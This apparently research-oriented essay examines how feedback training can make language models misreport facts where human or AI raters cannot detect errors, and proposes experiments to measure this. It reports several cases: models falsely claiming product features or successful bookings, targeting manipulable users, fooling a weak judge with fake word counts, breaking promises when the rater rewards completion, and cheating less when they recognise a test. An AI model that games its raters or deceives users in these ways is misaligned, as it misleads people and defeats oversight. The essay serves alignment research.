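Giving the model a fact makes it easier to check whether the model knows it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested a shopping assistant before and after feedback training for user satisfaction. The assistant could see the features of several products, while the customer could see only the prices. When the assistant was told that the cheapest product lacked the feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% after. When the information was missing, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

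The researchers also estimated the model's belief from the probability it gave to each option in a multiple-choice question. They conclude that training mainly weakened the link between belief and claim and did not confuse the model about the facts. Many of the false claims about absent features are therefore probably misreports. This is much better evidence of misreporting than the reading study provides. But the customer could not check any of the features, so we can't compare claims inside the blind spot with claims outside it. Asking the assistant about prices as well would have made that comparison possible.

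*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users who gave a thumbs up or down. In one environment, the model tried to book a ticket and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to respond badly when told about the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Here too, every user had the same blind spot.

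In another environment, which imitated therapy, only some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encourage them, while behaving properly with the others. This shows that training can make bad behaviour depend on who gives the feedback. But the bad behaviour was harmful advice, so the result doesn't show that false reports of fact would follow the same pattern.

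### Rewarding a separate honest account

OpenAI has tried training a model to report on its own work. As Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, the model answers the user and then writes a *confession*, which lists what a good answer should have done and whether its answer did it. Another AI model, the judge, rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

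Their argument works even with an imperfect judge. If a false confession fools the judge half the time, honesty still earns more reward as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. They expect the judge usually will, because checking one admitted fault is easier than searching for hidden ones. The argument fails where the judge accepts false accounts more often than true ones, as with the engineers who often couldn't confirm an honest report of a flaw.

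One experiment deliberately used a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words. The judge became worse at noticing such failures in the answers. Yet the model's confessions, which the same judge rewarded, became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of the failures.

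This is encouraging because the confessions were accurate where the judge was known to be weak. But the model could be reporting either the truth or whatever the judge will accept. Even a weak judge can confirm that a sentence has the wrong length once a confession points it out, so the model would admit the failure under either policy. Telling the two policies apart would require failures that the judge doesn't recognise even when the model admits them.

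The post also compares confessions before and after a newer round of training, on several kinds of bad behaviour that differed from the training tasks. After training, the model was more likely to say that the behaviour had made it fail an objective, except on a test of whether models deliberately do badly to avoid a restriction. Most of the apparent misses on that test were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not admit why. Barak and colleagues also found that a model more often fails to confess when it is confused than when it misbehaves on purpose, which suggests that some of the remaining false reports come from ignorance.

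They did not sort the remaining false confessions by whether the judge would have detected them. This matters because confession training doesn't require gold labels, so a developer could use it widely without noticing a blind spot in the judge. A separate AI model classified the confessions in the comparison, and it might make the same mistakes as the first judge.

### A study that would measure it

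None of these studies combines a measure of people's errors on each item, a knowledge check, and reports from before and after training. A study of code review could combine all three as follows.

1. **Measure the raters.** Take 40 kinds of bug with ten functions each, and confirm each bug by running the code. Show every function to engineers from the pool that will supply the feedback, with the report "correct" for some and "incorrect" for others. A kind is a blind spot if they approve the false report more often than the true one. With three engineers per report and ten minutes per judgment, this takes 400 hours, compared with 150 for the whole of Wen and colleagues' human study. Use half of the functions to find the blind spots and the other half to confirm them.
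2. **Record what the model reports and knows before training.** Ask for its report on new functions of each kind, and apply at least two knowledge checks. Make sure that the model and the raters can see all the code they need.
3. **Train two copies.** Reward one according to the engineers' judgments and the other according to gold labels. If one reward takes account of the explanations, the other should do so in the same way.
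4. **Repeat the reports and knowledge checks after each stage of training.** *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that models became less accurate on a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions after feedback training, but that the earlier stage of imitating sample answers contributed most of the fall. A single comparison of the first and last models would have blamed the wrong stage.
5. **Measure the raters again.** Have engineers who haven't seen these functions judge the trained models' reports, with and without the explanations. A rise in false approval only when they read the explanations would mean that the model had become more persuasive.

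The experimenter then compares misreports in the blind spots with misreports on matched controls, here bugs that the engineers usually catch. Invented results might look like this:

| Share of functions the model misreports | Before training | After engineers' feedback | After gold feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spots | 4% | 22% | 5% |
| Matched controls | 4% | 9% | 4% |

After training on the engineers' feedback, misreports are 13 points more common in the blind spots than on the controls (22% versus 9%). With gold feedback the difference is 1 point, so the engineers' mistakes account for about 12 points. The margin of error on that estimate is about 6 points, given 400 functions of each kind and treating the four shares as independent. The experimenter should again report the pass rates, because a copy that had lost its knowledge of how file paths work would give more false reports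 but fewer misreports.

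## Judge whether the misreports are adversarial

In the invented code-review results, the model trained on the engineers' feedback misreported 22% of the functions in their blind spots and 9% of the matched controls. It may have learned a fixed set of the engineers' mistakes, or it may answer according to what the engineers can catch. If a developer then teaches the engineers to spot path flaws, they will start catching the misreports in the first case, but in the second the misreports may move to flaws the engineers still miss.

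Misreports have *adversarial structure* if they occur where the rater can't catch them and would shift if the rater's blind spots changed. An overlap between misreports and blind spots is evidence only for the first condition. A model that copied 500 wrong labels on path flaws would have the same overlap, but it would keep misreporting path flaws after the engineers learned to catch them.

The blind spot also has to move while the training labels stay the same, or the model could simply copy the new mistakes.

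Misreports can have adversarial structure without any intent to deceive. Reinforcement learning penalises only the misreports a rater catches, so after one of the rater's blind spots is fixed, further training can shift misreports into another, even if nothing in the model represents the rater. A human simulator also has adversarial structure if it reports what its current rater would believe, even if it doesn't aim to deceive anyone.

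### Experiments that move the blind spot

An experimenter first needs two raters that differ almost only in their blind spots. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a suitable method for AI judges. The same judge, with the same instructions and settings, checks a text with or without seeing the material the text was supposed to respect. Apart from random variation, any difference in the defects it finds is due to whether it saw that material.

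For code, the experimenter could show rater A a log of open files but no list of directories, so that it misses path flaws. Rater B could get the list but not the log, so that it misses functions that leave a file open after an error. The experimenter should confirm both blind spots on separate functions before any training.

Four experiments can then distinguish between the explanations. In the last column, a model that *tracks the rater* may simulate the rater's opinion or answer in order to pass.

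| Experiment | Ignorance or shared difficulty | Copied mistakes | Model that tracks the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train one copy under each rater | Both copies give the same false reports | Each copy misreports in its own rater's blind spot | Each copy misreports in its own rater's blind spot |
| Tell one trained copy that its rater has changed | No change | No change | Misreports move to the new rater's blind spot |
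| Test a blind spot that contributed no training labels | Same rate as on matched controls | Same rate as on matched controls | Higher rate than on controls, if the model knows the rater misses such flaws |
| Make one kind of error detectable and train further | No rise in other kinds | Fewer misreports of that kind, no rise in others | Fewer misreports of that kind, more of another that still passes |

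Training separate copies rules out difficulty as an explanation. It can't distinguish copying from tracking by itself, but it can when combined with the second experiment. Here are invented results for two copies, each tested twice, counting only functions on which the model passed a knowledge check.

| Rater in training | Rater the model expects in the test | Path flaws misreported | Unclosed files misreported |
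|---|---|---|---|
| A (misses path flaws) | A | 24% | 4% |
| A (misses path flaws) | B | 16% | 12% |
| B (misses unclosed files) | A | 12% | 16% |
| B (misses unclosed files) | B | 4% | 24% |

If the copies had only learned fixed mistakes, the first two rows would be the same, and so would the last two. If they had only tracked the expected rater, the first row would match the third, and the second would match the fourth. For path flaws, changing the training rater changes the rate by 12 points whichever rater the model expects (24% versus 12%, and 16% versus 4%). Changing the expected rater changes it by 8 points (24% versus 16%, and 12% versus 4%). So both copying and tracking contribute, and only the 8-point difference is evidence of adversarial structure.

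Each percentage is based on 400 functions, so the margin of error on the 8 points is about 3 points if we treat the four rates as independent. This doesn't include variation between training runs, so the experimenter should train several copies of the model under each rater. The experimenter should also tell another copy that its rater has been replaced by one with the same weaknesses. If that copy's misreports change too, being told about a replacement has an effect by itself.

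The third experiment needs good controls. A model that copied mistakes on path flaws may extend them to similar flaws, so the new blind spot should look unlike the old one. The controls should be as rare in training as the new blind spot. A positive result shows that the model tracks the rater, but the model could still be simulating or answering to pass. By Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 5.2, a simulator can emerge even when no training label is wrong.

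The fourth experiment works only if the model can replace one misreport with another that serves the same purpose. For example, a model that reports on its own failed work could switch from claiming that the tests passed to claiming that the task was impossible if the rater starts checking the tests. But a model that classifies functions gains nothing from misreporting unclosed files when the rater learns to catch path flaws.

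Williams and colleagues saw a shift of this kind in their simulated ticket bookings. They used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking model then stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Copying can't easily explain this shift. But it happened during training, so it shows that training reinforced a behavior the filter missed, not that the model knew about the filter.

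### Telling a model that its rater has changed

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to change what models believed, because a capable model may recognise a sentence added to the prompt as a test or disbelieve it. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that treated an invented claim as true. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the automatic rater rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed.

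In earlier trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing. A model that changed its behaviour might therefore have been trying to please its users. Giving the rater and the leaders opposing preferences removes this ambiguity.

In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could either keep the promise or break it to finish a coding task. The researchers tested checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

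| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the rater rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the rater rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. It also widened on a second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report. The trend was similar when the documents concerned only coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Conflicts that didn't involve the rater showed much less change, so the late checkpoint had not simply become more responsive to everything it read.

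To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first applied it to models they had trained to please a known party. In short programming tasks, the model trained to please the rater changed its coding style by 81 percentage points when the rater and the users swapped preferences. The method mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the rater in three of four evaluations. The researchers attribute this to its weak training.

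This is the best evidence so far that a model's honesty can depend on what it believes about its rater. It doesn't show adversarial structure, because the documents changed what the rater rewards, not what the rater can detect. It also concerns broken promises rather than false reports about code. All the evidence on how the effect grows comes from a single training run.

The same method could test for adversarial structure directly. One set of documents would describe rater A's weakness, and the other would describe rater B's. Both sets should explain path flaws and unclosed files equally well, so that neither copy learns more about a flaw than the other. The documents should not describe models exploiting the weaknesses, because a copy might simply imitate that behaviour. Højmark and colleagues left model behaviour out of their documents for this reason.

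### Training on stated levels of oversight

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes a way to teach a model explicitly about its rater. Each training prompt includes a label describing whoever will judge the answer. After training, the developer uses a label for a better judge than any in the training data and hopes the model will answer accordingly.

In the more relevant of two experiments, Qwen2.5-7B checked a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem. Half of the users' answers were wrong. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point and accepting it earned *s* points. *s* was a random number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how much the rater liked agreement. The prompt labeled this as a "suggestibility level", which was between 33% and 100% in training and 0% in the test. The researchers compared this with training without labels and training with shuffled labels, with nine runs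 each.

| Training | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The original model's two figures add up to 100%, so false agreement is probably a share of all answers. If so, the model accepted about 95% of the wrong sums. It surely knew most of the correct sums, since small models can add single digits. With correct labels, false agreement also rose with the rater's stated suggestibility, so these misreports depended on the description of the rater.

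The average hides a split among the nine runs with correct labels. Six learned to respond strongly to the label, and the other three stayed about as agreeable as the original model. The unlabelled model was also an easy comparison to beat, because the reward gave it no reason to change. The average value of *s* was 1, so accepting a wrong sum earned as much on average as rejecting it. The labels indicated when *s* was below 1, as it was for half of the training range, and rejecting a wrong sum earned more. The 0% label therefore extended a pattern the model had already learned.

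The experiment shows that a model can learn to adjust its reports to a rater when the prompt describes the rater and the reward matches the description. It doesn't show that models do this after ordinary training. Because the rater's suggestibility applied equally to every wrong sum, the label changed how often the model misreported but not which sums it misreported. A closer test would use labels such as "does not check file paths" and "does not check for open files", followed by a label the model hasn't seen.

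In the other experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on political answers written from four partisan viewpoints, each with a label, and then asked for unbiased ones. An AI judge rated 64.8% of pairs of answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels only partly offset the harm done by the partisan data. Political balance is also not a question of fact, so these answers can't be misreports.

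The Alignment Research Center earlier discussed a similar proposal, in which a model trains on the judgments of a series of ever more careful raters. The model might learn to simulate a rater who is better than any in the series but can still be fooled. Labelling the raters helps, because the model then has to reproduce each one's mistakes. But it may learn what kind of data comes with each label, and it has seen no data labelled as coming from a perfect rater. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* responds that models will probably take such a label at least partly at face value. The addition experiment supports this for a question anyone can check. In a real blind spot, though, nobody could tell whether the model was giving the true answer or the answer a slightly better rater would give.

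### Whether role-playing models believe what they say

A human simulator has to keep what is true separate from what the rater would believe. Role-play requires something similar, because a model playing Aristotle says that the Sun orbits the Earth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) investigates whether such a model also comes to treat the statement as true.

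They used 15 historical characters, ten real people and five general types. For each character they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 on the same topics that the character would have rejected. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements scored the statements on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. The researchers also had the model assert a false statement, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded how often it stood by the claim. Finally, they asked it questions whose answers depended on the claim.

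They compared fine-tuning on in-character answers with a deeper form of character training, which also teaches the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character. They also tested models with emergent misalignment caused by training on narrow bad examples. The results are for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Rise in probe score of false statements | Stands by them when challenged | Reasons from them |
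|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is only roughly comparable to the others, because the misaligned models were given different false statements and their probe score covers only those that deny or endorse historical atrocities. The first row shows that a model can learn to answer as a character with false beliefs while its own representation of the truth hardly changes. That model stood by 65% of the true statements its character would have accepted, so it wasn't just giving in to every challenge.

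Another result is more directly relevant to simulators. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a second probe to separate the false statements a character would have believed from those the character would have rejected. Its direction in the activations was almost unrelated to that of the truth probe. This suggests that the model has separate representations of what a character would accept and what is true. But the statements people once believed may also sound more plausible, and the second probe could be detecting that instead.

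These characters weren't raters, and nothing rewarded the model for pleasing them. The truth probe may also track how coherent or likely a statement is, and its score for an individual statement only weakly predicted whether the model would stand by it (a correlation of 0.21). The study makes it plausible that a model could answer as its rater would while keeping the true answer internally, but it doesn't show that any model does so. The deeper training suggests that false answers can turn into something closer to beliefs, in which case the model's false reports would no longer be misreports.

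### What a null result rules out

Suppose an experimenter tests 300 functions from a blind spot, all of which passed the knowledge check, and finds no misreports. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. The experimenter can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, when there are no misreports, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of functions tested. A rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 misreports in a million such functions, and lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 functions.

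The limit is higher if the functions resemble one another. If they came from 30 templates, and functions from the same template all behaved alike, it would be about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the test detects every misreport. If it detects only 60% of them, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.7%. The experimenter can measure the detection rate by running the same test on a model trained to misreport in that blind spot. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their method working, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't track its rater or that the documents didn't work.

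More importantly, the limit applies only to functions of the kind tested. Planted blind spots may be simpler than real ones, or easier to recognise. The Alignment Research Center similarly objects to training models in simulations where the truth is known, because a model that reports what it knows in the simulation may not do so in the real world.

Nobody can sample from an unknown blind spot, but two teams can estimate how many they have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 of the engineers' blind spots and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's 20. If it also found half of all the blind spots, there are about 30. The two teams together have found 25, so they have missed about five. This estimate is probably too low, because a blind spot that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other.

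General benchmarks are even weaker evidence. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on their most harmful models and often found no change from before training. They found no difference for the model that had learned to target only 2% of users. Adding safety data to the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge looked for signs that the model thought it was being tested and that this influenced a substantive choice. The judge found such signs in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As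 cheema points out, the card gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed as a result, so readers can't tell how much to correct the audit's findings.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured such a change in a small experiment, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that told the model the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative, and the line was unusually blunt. But with an effect as large as Fable 5.2's, a model could pass an obvious test of misreporting and still misreport in ordinary use.

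Experimenters can make the same comparison by running every item with and without such a line. If the misreport rate changes, a null result on recognisable tests is weak evidence about normal use. If it doesn't change, the model may have recognised the test both times, so the items should also look like the model's everyday work. Functions from real projects, each with a flaw that engineers missed, are better for this than short exercises.

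### The worst-case objection

One can object that no finite set of tests is enough, because for any set we can describe a model that answers truthfully on every test in it and simulates its rater everywhere else. The Alignment Research Center used this style of argument to judge the 197 proposals it received for eliciting latent knowledge. A proposal did not count as a solution if the reviewers could describe a plausible situation in which training would still produce a model that simulates its rater.

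Some of these situations would also defeat the tests in this section. A test that recognises simulators by how easily they can be adapted to predict people's behaviour would fail on a simulator with such a tangled internal structure that adapting it was as hard as building a new predictor. A model could also have learned to simulate a rater more careful than the experts who supplied the gold labels. It would pass every rater swap and every planted error, and would fail only where those experts would be fooled too, so no gold label would reveal the failure.

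This argument correctly rules out a guarantee, but it is much weaker evidence about how likely such a model is. Most of the counterexamples assume that simulating a rater is simpler or faster for the model than reporting what it has worked out. Experiments can test whether this is true of a particular model and task. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, for example, larger models copied fewer of their raters' errors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that copying always becomes the easier option as models improve.

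Tests can also be useful without giving a guarantee. One well-confirmed set of misreports that shifts when the raters' blind spot is moved is enough to show that a training method can fail. Friedl and colleagues prove theorems that support the worst-case view, but they also call for benchmarks and for models with known hidden knowledge on which to test elicitation methods.

Tests can also rank methods. If one method leaves misreports on 20% of the functions in planted blind spots and another on 3%, a developer has a reason to prefer the second, but a weak one if that method happens to suit planted errors. The experimenter can check by re-ranking the methods on a different family of blind spots, such as ones found in real code reviews. If the order stays the same across several dissimilar families, it is more likely to hold for blind spots nobody has found.
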